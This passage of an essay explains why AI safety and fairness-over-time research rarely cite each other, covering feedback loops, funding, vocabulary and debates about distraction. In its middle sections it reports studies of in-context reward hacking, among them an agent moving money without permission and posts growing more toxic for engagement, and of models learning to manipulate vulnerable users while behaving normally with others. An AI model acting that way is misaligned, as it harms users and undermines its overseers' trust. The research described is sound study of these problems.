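One of their examples shows how little it takes to start this process. A service must choose a single setting for all its users, half of whom want −1 and half 1. A user's loss is the squared distance from the setting they want. The setting with the lowest average loss is 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. Retraining would never change this setting if the groups stayed exactly equal.

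Suppose one group happens to reach 52% of users. The best setting moves to 0.04, which lowers that group's loss to 0.92 and raises the other's to 1.08. With the retention rule in the example, about 40% of the larger group stay for the next round, but only 34% of the smaller group do. Even if equal numbers of new users join from both groups, the imbalance grows by about a tenth each round at first. In the end, the service suits the larger group perfectly, and the smaller group's loss reaches 4.

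The same thing happened in a classification example that began with 1,000 users in each group and similar accuracy for both. Random variation gave one group a slight lead, and after 500 rounds the data contained almost nobody from the other.

Hashimoto and colleagues recommend distributionally robust optimisation. Instead of minimising the average loss, it prepares for the worst reweighting of the data within a set limit, so people whom the system serves badly count for more. This protects any group above a chosen minimum size, even if the developer doesn't know that the group exists. If the smallest group makes up a share α of users, the limit on reweighting has to be

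(1/α − 1)².

This value is 16 for a group that makes up 20% of the population and 361 for a group that makes up 5%, so protecting very small groups means preparing for much more extreme cases. In a test of text autocompletion with paid online workers, the method made minority users more satisfied.

People leave different services for different reasons, which makes it harder to choose a fairness rule. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) compares how group sizes change under different rules. It assumes that people leave a diagnostic service because of its errors and a lender because of its rejections. A rule that equalises approval rates might therefore keep both groups of loan applicants but not both groups of patients.

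### Side effects and changed preferences

The closest general idea in AI safety is the side effect, as when a robot knocks over a vase while moving a box, in an example from Amodei and colleagues. They discuss penalising the robot for changing its surroundings, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Liu and colleagues make a similar comparison when they measure harm against the loans the bank would have chosen to make. Both measures depend on the baseline, so if the baseline is an unequal society, a system that leaves the inequality alone counts as having no side effects.

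A recommender system can change what people want as a side effect. In a 2020 experiment, Krueger and colleagues tested when a learner would exploit such changes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed a way to predict them before deployment in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They trained a model on records of past behaviour to predict how users' preferences change, then used it to estimate how a new recommender would affect those preferences. They also penalised changes outside a range they treated as safe, which might be based on how preferences would have developed without the recommender. In simulations, this approach avoided manipulation and still kept users engaged.

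### Language models that respond to their own results

The policing loop requires an algorithm that keeps taking in new data, but a language model can form a loop during use, without retraining, because its output can change the world and then return as part of its next input. Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt studied this in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). In-context reward hacking occurs when a model pursuing an objective through such a loop causes harmful side effects.

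One of the two mechanisms they described is output refinement, in which the model keeps improving the same piece of work. Their example is a model that writes Twitter posts, receives engagement data on its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial. In their experiments, both engagement and toxicity rose over successive versions.

In policy refinement, the model changes its general approach. For example, a model paying a bill may get an error because the account has too little money, and may then move money from another account without the owner's permission. A test in which the account has enough money would never reveal this, so Pan and colleagues introduced errors into simulated tasks. As the models tried to work around the errors, they violated more of the constraints that a user would expect them to respect.

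Pan and colleagues recommend testing models over more rounds, with more kinds of feedback and with unusual events. Their experiments used models available by early 2024. The experiments show how the loop works, but not how often it occurs in models people use now.

Later research examined what happens when developers also retrain a model on its users' reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who rewarded them for it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly show the harm.

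### The same loops in both literatures

The table follows the classification by Pagan and colleagues and gives the number of fairness papers, out of 24, that they found on each kind of loop. Some papers appear more than once. "Strategic" means people respond deliberately to get a better decision. The last column is an inference, because Pagan and colleagues classified only fairness research.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Fairness papers | Fairness example | Nearest AI safety example |
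|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | 3 | Minority users leave a service | A recommender gains by changing who its users are |
| Individual | What people are really like | 2, and 6 strategic | News recommendations change opinions | A recommender makes users easier to satisfy |
| Feature | What the system observes | 7, and 8 strategic | A loan changes a credit score | A language model reads the results of its earlier posts |
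| Model | Which data the system learns from | 5 | Patrols determine which crimes enter the record | Developers retrain a chatbot on reactions to its answers |
| Outcome | The result that the system predicts | 1 | A higher interest rate causes a default | A forecast of a bank run causes one |

The two literatures overlap most in the second row. Pagan and colleagues found only two fairness papers in which decisions change people themselves without strategic behaviour, and both are about recommendations and opinions. AI safety researchers treat this process as a central problem.

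In-context reward hacking fits the table least well. The classification describes systems that make decisions about people, but the model in the Twitter example makes no such decisions and receives information about its own output. This difference affects how the loop can be broken. A police department can keep patrol discoveries out of the algorithm's data, but a developer can't break the loop by freezing the language model, because the feedback reaches the model through the text it processes during use.

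Pagan and colleagues also simulated each loop in a recommender with 1,000 users in two groups of about equal size. In one simulation, users left if the system did not recommend a particular item to them, and new users tended to come from whichever group was larger. The group with less interest in the item shrank from 504 users to 89. In another, recommendations changed users' interests, and the groups became less alike.

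In a third simulation, the system began by underestimating one group's interest, and new clicks gradually corrected the mistake. A feedback loop can therefore remove a bias as well as create one, depending on whether the new data are more accurate than the old.

### Who is harmed, and does the system seek the change?

In all of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, the recommender follows a fixed rule and shows the item to anyone whose predicted interest is above 50%. The simulations measure what happens to each group, but a system with a fixed rule cannot learn to cause changes for its own benefit. Krueger and colleagues tested whether a system could learn to do this. They measured how much the users changed, but not which users were worse off.

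The same difference appears in most of the research in this section. Ensign and colleagues' urn model has no objective, and the bank in Liu and colleagues' model is set up to seek profit only one step ahead, so neither model could show a system learning to bring about a change over several rounds. In the safety research, a toxicity score for a set of posts does not record whom the posts attack. Williams and colleagues are a partial exception because they studied harm to a small minority, but they defined that minority by its response to manipulation, not as a social group.

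The conclusion that the two fields neglect each other's question is inferred from only a few papers. Some omissions are easier to document because the researchers mention them. Liu and colleagues leave effects on individuals, and on the spread of scores within a group, to future work. Jabbari and Wang acknowledge that a small difference between group averages does not guarantee fair treatment of individuals. Pagan and colleagues list fields they hope to work with, including adversarial machine learning and control theory, but not AI safety.

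Jabbari and Wang discuss a neighbouring part of safety research, reinforcement learning under safety constraints. They say that the mathematics is closely connected, since most definitions of fairness can also be written as constraints. In their view, the difference is that such research usually limits a cost that depends on the state of the system, while a fairness constraint compares groups. This links the two literatures, but through methods and not feedback loops. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Amodei and others for errors in speech recognition, so that citation is not a link to safety research, as the name might suggest.

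Some police software could raise both questions at once. Semsar and colleagues describe a patrol planner by Barbosa and colleagues that uses reinforcement learning. It receives a reward when a patrol is present at a crime and a penalty when a crime happens with no patrol there. If a department trained such a planner on its own crime records, unrecorded crimes would bring no penalty. The planner could then score well by keeping officers where they record many offences and avoiding places where residents rarely call the police.

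This is a prediction, which Semsar and colleagues do not report. To test it, researchers could train one planner to value only the next day's reward and another to value later rewards too, then check whether the second concentrates patrols more. They would also have to record which neighbourhoods got too many patrols and which got too few.

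## Why the communities diverged

Most published explanations concern the split between AI ethics and AI safety as a whole. An explanation of the narrower gap between AI safety and research on fairness over time must identify a cause that was already present in 2020, when Krueger and colleagues wrote about systems that change their own data and cited nothing on strategic classification, delayed impact or predictive policing. The cause must also affect researchers who prove theorems about classifiers, since they wrote much of the research on fairness over time.

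### Present harms and future ones

The most familiar explanation is that researchers in the two fields worry about different harms. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), published after a March 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, describes the stereotypes of an ethics researcher who cares about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, and an alignment researcher who cares about human extinction. Many people fit neither, but the essay identifies one real disagreement behind many of the others. Alignment researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build AI agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers consider this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Researchers who don't expect such agents have little reason to read work on how to restrain them.

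The same disagreement affects what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call the simplest definition the Safety Conception. It includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce the harms that AI systems cause. A study of lending rules that lower borrowers' credit scores would qualify. They argue that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

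Different time horizons explain little of the gap between AI safety and fairness dynamics, because much of the fairness research, such as the work on delayed impact, studies harm that arrives late. The safety researchers also considered present harms. Krueger and colleagues cited many works on the harms of social media but missed the research on loans and policing.

The explanation better accounts for the lack of citations from fairness research to AI safety research. A bank's credit model can't escape its owner's control, so Perdomo and colleagues had no obvious reason to read about machines that might escape control.

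### Models that judge people and agents that pursue goals

Another explanation is that the fields study different things, with safety researchers treating alignment as a problem of control and ethics researchers treating it as a problem of justice. Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to social systems that build past inequality into technology and spread it.

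This difference also appears in the mathematics of fairness dynamics. Strategic classification deals with people who game a model, whereas in reward hacking the model does the gaming, so a safety researcher who wants to restrain a scheming model may not think to look in the strategic classification literature.

There is some direct evidence for this explanation. Perdomo and colleagues had a mathematical reason, not a political one, for not treating their problem as reinforcement learning, the usual setting for safety research on agents.

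Perdomo et al. and Krueger et al. both used the example of a recommender system that changes what its users want. Their difference in subject can explain why they built different models, but not why neither group cited the other's field when discussing the example they shared.

### Is it mathematics against social science?

Some critics think the communities are divided mainly by method. In the 2023 *Science* editorial *AI safety on whose terms?*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety could not answer critical questions. They wanted a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it.

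A survey of 93 AI safety and ethics researchers gives this view some support. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked them what they thought of research with human subjects, such as interviews and behavioural experiments, and interviewed 17 of them. Researchers with a technical background tended to value such work less and to collaborate less across disciplines. Bo and colleagues attribute the differences in opinion largely to unfamiliar methods and disagreement about what counts as valid evidence. Researchers also lacked time, money and access to participants.

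The survey recruited respondents mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together. Attendees are probably more open to other disciplines than most of their colleagues, so the division in the wider field could be sharper than the survey suggests.

However, fairness dynamics is as mathematical as alignment theory, and none of the work described here required interviews with affected people such as loan applicants. Hardt et al. and Perdomo et al. mainly proved theorems. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021), published at ICML, replaced the standard assumptions about how people respond to a classifier. *Strategic ML* (Rosenfeld, 2024), a tutorial at the same conference, taught the subject as an extension of ordinary binary classification.

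If method were the main barrier, alignment theorists should know the technical part of the fairness literature best, but there is no sign of this in the 2020 reference lists. A split between technical and social research therefore can't be the whole explanation. It could still matter indirectly, because a safety researcher who sees "fair" in a title might assume the paper is social science and skip it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

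Bo and colleagues' result may also apply to divisions between technical groups, a use that critics of technical research did not intend. If technical researchers generally collaborate less across disciplines, two such groups could each stay within their own specialism even without disagreeing about methods.

### Conferences, companies and forums

AI safety developed its own ways of training people and sharing results. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe the field as an epistemic community, a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They studied its online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

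Ahmed and colleagues open with the example of a computer science student who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and finds forums on the future of AI. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the forums. This student could build a career in AI safety without ever attending a conference that includes research on lending. Ahmed and colleagues did not study AI ethics in the same depth, so their work can't show that safety researchers are more closed than others.

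Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports why many safety researchers avoid academic publishing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. David Krueger, first author of the 2020 paper on auto-induced distribution shift, listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities had given for not publishing at machine learning conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write conference papers, and were busy with other things.

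The first of these reasons affects citations most directly. An author who writes for close colleagues has little need to survey a neighbouring field. An academic reviewer from that field might have pointed out the missing citations.

Academics were also wary of AI safety research. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most of them regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how models work internally, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. This could help explain why fairness researchers, who mostly worked in universities, did not cite safety research.

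Separate publishing explains the division between safety and ethics better than it explains the 2020 papers. Krueger and colleagues first presented their idea at a workshop at an academic machine learning conference. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* had won a best paper award at ICML in 2018, so any safety researcher who followed that conference had a good chance of hearing about it.

Forum readers can also identify missing citations, as reviewers do. The oracle researchers asked readers of their post for earlier research, and Alex Pan pointed them to performative prediction.

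### Who paid for the research

Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that tries to find the causes where money and effort do the most good. Many of its members consider AI an existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the movement's money helped AI safety grow, including grants in 2022 from a fund backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund closed when his company, FTX, went bankrupt.

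According to Transformer, donors close to effective altruism still dominate the funding of AI safety outside companies. One of them, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the effects of very powerful AI. It is also Transformer's main funder. Governments began funding AI safety later. When Lazar and Nelson wrote their editorial in 2023, the United Kingdom had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models.

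Grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) are evidence against the idea that funding separated fairness dynamics from AI safety by paying people to work on different questions in different organisations. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019) lists eight doctoral students who were to receive about $2.3 million over five years under the funder's programme on risks from advanced AI. Three of them had already helped write central papers on fairness dynamics. Lydia Liu and Max Simchowitz co-wrote *Delayed Impact*, and Smitha Milli was the first author of *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*.

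Later groups of fellows show the same mixture:

| Year | Fellow | Advisers | Research described in the fellowship profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Lydia Liu | Hardt and Michael Jordan | Learning algorithms with good long-term effects on society |
| 2019 | Smitha Milli | Hardt and Dragan | Systems that act on human values despite complex human behaviour |
| 2020 | Frances Ding | Jacob Steinhardt and Hardt | Algorithms for changing environments and people who adapt |
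| 2021 | Meena Jagadeesan | Hardt, Jordan and Steinhardt | Incentives that decision systems create, and fairness over several stages |

In 2020, Open Philanthropy funded Ding alongside Dan Hendrycks, whose profile describes his search for the components of safe AI. It planned to bring fellows together once or twice a year to learn about each other's work.

These grants supported individual researchers and don't show that the funder was particularly interested in lending or policing. It chose fellows partly for their interest in the long-term effects of AI, and the earliest papers came before the grants. Even so, a leading funder of research on AI risk was paying some of the main researchers in fairness dynamics and introducing them to safety researchers, so its money is unlikely to have kept the two groups apart.

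*Measuring the Machine* (2026) accepts that financial interests and competition contributed to the wider split but calls it simplistic to treat them as the only cause.

### Two groups on one campus

The University of California, Berkeley, is the best place to test whether the groups diverged because they never met. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) there in 2016 to work on alignment. Hardt was also at Berkeley, working on strategic classification and delayed impact.

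Milli belonged to both groups and had two advisers, Hardt and Anca Dragan, a principal investigator at CHAI. In January 2019, CHAI (2019) announced on its website that Milli had presented two papers, both written with Dragan, at FAT*, the fairness conference now called FAccT. One was about reconstructing a model from the explanations it gives. The other, *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, was about fairness dynamics, and CHAI, an alignment centre, was advertising it as its own work.

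Milli's fellowship profile presents the two subjects as parts of a single problem. It describes research on systems that are more "value-aligned" and gives two examples of how human behaviour makes this difficult. One is learning what users want when they don't act rationally, which is a standard problem in alignment. The other is making the right decision about people who adapt strategically to the decision rule, which is strategic classification.

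Geographic distance can't be the whole explanation for the citation gap. Transformer notes that AI safety is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Perdomo and colleagues worked in the Bay Area, at Berkeley, so few fairness researchers had better opportunities to meet people from the other field. Yet they cited two of Milli's papers on strategic classification and nothing on AI safety.

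Contact there may have had effects that could not appear in reference lists from 2020. Jagadeesan and Steinhardt later co-wrote the 2024 paper on in-context reward hacking with Alexander Pan, its first author. He is probably the Pan who had told the oracle researchers about performative prediction. If so, one of the clearest transfers between the literatures came through someone who worked with one of Hardt's students.

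These cases involve only a handful of people. They show that one person can work in both fields and that researchers in the two fields can share an adviser, but they do not show how often ideas passed between the groups. A researcher who works in both fields may still cite only alignment research in alignment papers and only fairness research in fairness papers. Milli's colleagues could then read everything Milli wrote on one subject without learning about the other.

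### Different names for the same process

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* points out that the two communities have different jargon and habits of conversation, and have often had little real contact. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured the difference in vocabulary by finding words that were frequent in one field's titles and abstracts but rare in the other's. "Injustice", "disparity" and "recourse" appeared mainly in ethics papers, while words for catastrophic risks, technical bugs and hidden backdoors appeared mainly in safety papers.

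They also warn that when two communities divide up the work without discussing how the parts fit together, one may rediscover the other's concepts without citing them. Their evidence is about ethics as a whole, but the terms in fairness dynamics and AI safety differ just as much:

| What happens | Usual terms in fairness dynamics | Usual terms in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| A system changes its own later data | Performativity, feedback loop | Auto-induced distribution shift |
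| A published forecast turns out to match the outcome | Performative stability | Fixed point, self-fulfilling prophecy |
| A score rises without the quality behind it | Gaming, strategic manipulation | Reward hacking |
| A stricter test costs honest people more | Social burden | No established term |

Keyword searches miss related work because of these differences in terminology. The last row is the hardest case, because a safety researcher who has no word for the problem would not know what to search for.

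The oracle research is the best evidence for this explanation. The researchers had not known the name "performative prediction", and they began to use the concept as soon as they heard of it. They would hardly have done so if they had been hostile to the other field or thought it irrelevant.

Vocabulary also explains only part of the divergence. Both fields use Goodhart's law, and an article on AIhub introduces strategic classification by quoting it. A safety researcher who searched for "Goodhart's law" and "classification" would probably have found the right papers. The separate vocabularies are also partly a result of the separation, since groups that talk to each other regularly tend to settle on the same words. The difference in terms may have begun as a small effect of the separation and later become a cause of it.

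### The charge of distraction

The angriest dispute between the fields is over whether talk of existential risk distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) traces this worry to a 2016 article in *Nature* by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. In 2023, after ChatGPT made AI a public issue, a *Nature* editorial told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

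| | The charge | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | Stories about extinction draw attention away from bias, misinformation and lost jobs | People can worry about both, and one worry may strengthen the other |
| Money and talent | Funders and students turn to speculative risks while AI is hurting people now | Some safety researchers deny that their field has more resources |
| Company interests | Talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which helps companies recruit, raise money and influence regulation | A warning can be useful to a company and still be correct |
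| Priorities | Real harms should come before hypothetical ones | If AI escapes human control, work on today's harms will have missed the main danger |

Not all critics dismiss extreme risks. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) objects to letting a single scenario dominate the subject, arguing that this sidelines engineers who are repairing unreliable systems today and may persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations.

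#### Testing the charge on the public

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim in the first row of the table in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and some in Britain. Each participant in the treatment groups read five headlines with short opening texts, all about either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results.

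Headlines about existential risk made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third experiments. The next table shows the effect of the same headlines on people's ratings of *immediate* harms. A negative number would support the claim that such headlines distract people from those harms.

| What people rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
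|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Whether AI could cause immediate harms | 1–10 | Not measured | +0.14 |
| How likely the harms were | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How serious they would be | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so some results were bound to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the +0.18 in the first row remained clearly significant, and it goes against the charge of distraction. The −0.42, the only result that looks like distraction, narrowly missed the usual threshold and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

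Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that stories about existential risk make people care less about immediate harms. The online essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further, concluding from the same experiments that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That is too strong, because the experiments measured only what members of the public thought just after reading a few headlines, and much of the charge is about how governments, funders and researchers divide their time and money. A grant spent on one project can't be spent on another, whereas someone filling in a questionnaire can rate two risks highly.

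Research on campaign messages also suggests that talk of extinction competes poorly for public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find the threat hard to connect to their own lives. They report that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for organisations that want the public to engage with AI policy, so they have a practical interest in which messages succeed.

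#### Did the quarrel cause the gap?

Hostility made contact less pleasant. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* mentions alignment researchers who went to ethics conferences and asked people directly why they dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI. Such questions may have been normal among alignment researchers, but the people they asked felt interrogated. The essay withholds some of its references and the names of its advisers out of concern for the subject's sensitivity.

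The dispute is partly about who may use the word "safety". Wang (2024) notes in *Contesting AI Safety* that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights addressed discrimination and bias under the heading of safe and effective systems. Others resent such broad definitions. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, called mixing existential risk with bias "totally absurd" in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*.

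The timing of the open conflict does not fit the gap with fairness dynamics, however. The conflict dates mostly from 2023, three years after Perdomo and colleagues and Krueger and colleagues failed to cite each other's fields. In 2023, while the public quarrel was at its worst, Oesterheld and colleagues published their detailed comparison of oracles and performative prediction, and citation between the fields increased in this small area.

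The complaints about AI ethics also apply poorly to research on fairness over time. Roytburg and Miller describe a common objection that engineers can't easily turn demands for justice or inclusion into changes to a model. But Ensign and colleagues gave police departments an exact rule for correcting their crime data, and Milli and colleagues gave banks a range of cut-offs to choose from.

### Does the gap need a special explanation?

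The citation gap may not be unusual, since specialised fields rarely cite each other. Transformer criticises AI safety's isolation but agrees that silos and gatekeeping are common wherever people become experts. Its example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, where researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers ignore the established conferences and reinvent existing methods. Both groups do technical work on the same language models, and they are not divided by a dispute over present and future harms.

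Many of the newcomers in this example came from AI safety, so it might show a habit of that community rather than a general feature of science. Bo and colleagues mention similar tensions between disciplines in computational healthcare and environmental science, which have no connection to AI safety. But they describe disagreements about methods and evidence, and give no citation rates to compare.

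The history of these ideas better supports the sceptic. Machine learning also developed without drawing on the 1954 theorems on public forecasts. The two 2020 papers shared no references even on the general problem of changing data, which is unrelated to fairness or catastrophe. AI safety papers were still rare in 2020.

Krueger and colleagues and the oracle researchers both looked for earlier work but at first missed it in the other field, while Hu and colleagues found a similar paper from their own community within months. Of the evidence, this contrast looks least like ordinary specialisation. A sceptic can reply that this is just what belonging to a community means, and that people in every field overlook things when they search outside it.

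Different mathematical models, different terminology and a lack of mutual acquaintances are enough to explain the citation gaps known so far. None of these requires hostility between the groups or a funder who wanted them apart. Hostility may matter more for AI ethics as a whole, where more of the disagreement is about politics and priorities.

Reference lists could help to separate these causes. If safety researchers avoid fairness research because of what it stands for, they should cite theoretical papers on strategic behaviour more often when the title and abstract don't mention fairness. *Strategic Classification* doesn't mention it in either place, whereas *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* does so in its title. Krueger and colleagues cited neither paper, which fits the explanation that they didn't find the literature better than the explanation that they avoided it. A real test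 would need hundreds of papers of each kind.

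## Attempts to connect the two literatures

Krueger and colleagues submitted their AI safety paper in September 2020 without citing *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. Two months later, another safety researcher, Critch (2020), included *Delayed Impact* in a reading list in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. Critch also scored ten research areas on how much they could help prevent AI from causing disasters at least as bad as human extinction, and gave fairness a far higher score than preference learning, a core part of alignment research.

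### A safety researcher's case for fairness

The table gives scores out of ten for three of the ten areas. Interpretability aims to make a model's reasoning understandable to people, and preference learning trains systems on what people want.

| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
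| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Helpfulness accounts for harmful uses, so an area loses points if companies are likely to use it dangerously. Educational value is what a researcher worried about extinction would learn from the area. Neglect compares technical progress with the amount needed, so a fashionable area can still score high. The 2030 figures were forecasts, and Critch called all the scores "entirely subjective".

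Preference learning scored 1 because companies already had commercial reasons to develop it. Critch thought further progress would mainly bring powerful systems to market sooner, leaving less time to agree on rules for them.

The main argument for fairness research is political. Critch expected the public and governments to make many demands of AI companies over the next 10 to 30 years, such as that AI be fair or not lead to human extinction. A company can resist a demand by saying that nobody knows how to meet it, which is easier to say when a solution is ten years away than when it is one. Researchers who publish workable methods early therefore make it easier to turn the demand into a legal or professional standard. Critch thought fairness research was already doing this for one demand, and so was strengthening the case for governing AI at all.

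For example, a regulator might want to ban lending rules that lower a disadvantaged group's credit scores. Liu and colleagues' outcome curve offers a way to estimate a rule's effect in advance, which the regulator could use if banks object that no one can know it.

Critch also hoped that work on fairness would teach researchers to think about society as a whole and the people their systems affect. He thought it might also make them more sensitive to abuses of power, since it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say.

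In a 2020 forum post, Critch recommended *Delayed Impact* and five other fairness papers, mostly because they dealt with social values that are hard to put into code. The post names the wrong authors for *Delayed Impact* and does not discuss the paper's finding about harm over time. It is still a clear reference from AI safety to research on fairness over time, though a count of published papers would miss it.

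### Objections from other safety researchers

Most objections were to the low scores for alignment. Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, questioned the assumption that companies release a system as soon as it reaches a fixed level of reliability. He argued that if companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, better methods will lead them to release more reliable systems as well as release them sooner. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that it is roughly correct to ignore everything else.

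Christiano asked what technical problem would remain once an AI system could faithfully serve one person. He suggested that firms and governments could use the same methods, and that people's AI systems could represent them in markets and democracies. Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful assistant doesn't automatically make society healthier. In his view, people may fight over what the systems are doing and whether it is fair, so a system has to fit into society as well as obey its user.

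Strategic classification already offered a small example of this. The bank's cut-off of 650 does exactly what the bank wants but harms good borrowers. Milli and colleagues' measure of social burden quantifies that harm, and could have made Critch's answer more precise.

A commenter called Nisan reversed the political argument, saying that better alignment methods could also support a demand that companies not sell products that do things nobody wants. Rohin Shah similarly argued that a regulator's demand for fairness will be vague, and that developers will need ways to turn examples of acceptable behaviour into something a system can learn. On this view, preference learning is one tool for meeting demands for fairness, and its score of 1 is too low.

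Koen Holtman doubted that governments had to wait for research. Makers of medical equipment must document how they develop and test their products, and a regulator can keep a product off the market if the process is not good enough. Governments could impose the same duties on AI companies without new techniques. This objection is good where the demand is for oversight, but weaker for delayed harm. An inspector can check that a bank kept records, but needs something like Liu and colleagues' model to judge whether its lending rule will hurt people.

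Daniel Filan worried that Critch treated public demands as good by default, when many are unjust or ineffective. Critch agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands, but valued technical researchers beginning to consider fairness at all, even without agreeing on the best definition. "When things are more fair, people fight less," Critch wrote. *Delayed Impact*, a paper on Critch's reading list, gives Filan's worry some support by showing that meeting a demand for equal lending rates can hurt the group it is meant to help.

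### From biased data to civil war

Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues (2023) presented *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* at the Stanford Existential Risks Conference. They argue that bias can grow through a feedback loop in which a biased model makes life worse for some group and the next model learns from the results. Bias in hiring, lending, health care and sentencing can also combine, since problems in one area can cause problems in another. Poor health, for example, makes it harder to get an education or a job.

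Institutions may find it hard to give up biased AI systems because they have built other software around them or lack staff to replace them. People harmed by the systems protest, and some may turn to violence if nothing changes. Bohdal and colleagues expect biased AI to be only one of several pressures on society, along with climate change. They give the example of Syria, where drought is thought to have contributed to the 2011 uprising and the civil war that followed. Unrest that led to civil war in many countries could endanger civilisation.

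This last step is the weakest. Bohdal and colleagues give it about a sentence and don't estimate how likely it is. Their historical examples, such as the French Revolution and the Arab Spring, suggest that unfairness can help bring down governments, but none shows that it can bring down civilisation, and none involved AI.

The first step also needs more support. In their simple model, bias compounds, multiplying by a factor β with each generation of systems. If β is 1.1, bias roughly doubles in seven generations. To support the claim that β is usually above 1, they cite research showing that models can be more biased than their training data. But this research is about one round of training, and the effect over many rounds depends on how each system's decisions change the data used to train the next. In the policing example, neighbourhood A's share of patrols rises by less each week, whereas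 under compound growth it would rise by more. In one of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, new data even removed the bias.

Bohdal and colleagues recommend a "science of iterative bias amplification" to study how the decisions of current systems affect the fairness of later ones. Much of that science already existed. Ensign and colleagues had modelled feedback loops in predictive policing in 2017, and in 2018 Liu and colleagues had published on lending and Hashimoto and colleagues on user retention. Bohdal and colleagues cite none of these studies. They do cite *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, a 2022 paper by Mishler and Dalmasso on performative prediction, but only to support a general statement that fairness methods often fail when data change. They do not mention that in performative prediction the model itself causes the change.

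This omission of research on fairness over time is surprising because the team knew fairness research well. Hospedales had co-written a set of fairness tests for medical imaging.

### Start with problems or with communities?

Two of the large studies of AI ethics and AI safety end with proposals for connecting the fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh first distinguish four ways researchers deal with the disagreements between the two fields.

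| Mode | What researchers do | Possible benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try mainly to discredit the other side | Exposes hidden assumptions | Personal attacks that put off newcomers |
| Disengagement | Avoid the disagreement, often in the name of neutrality | Less friction for a while | Crude stereotypes go unchallenged |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Share venues but keep separate agendas | Both sides stay visible | Problems that concern both get missed |
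| Critical bridging | Map the disagreements and work together where possible | Progress on shared problems | Compromise may weaken needed criticism |

They favour critical bridging, which can mean connecting communities, worldviews or problems. They chose problems because they expected that work on a shared problem would create new areas of research and later bring people together, and partly because they had not done the sociological and anthropological research needed to plan how to connect communities or worldviews. They suggest measures such as structured debates, joint attempts to make systems fail, and standards that both fields help to write.

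Roytburg and Miller consider the barriers more social and institutional than intellectual, and make three proposals:

- Shared benchmarks. A test might require a model to resist jailbreaking and also treat groups fairly.
- Shared venues. Conferences could hold joint tracks and doctoral meetings that require technical researchers and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both sides.
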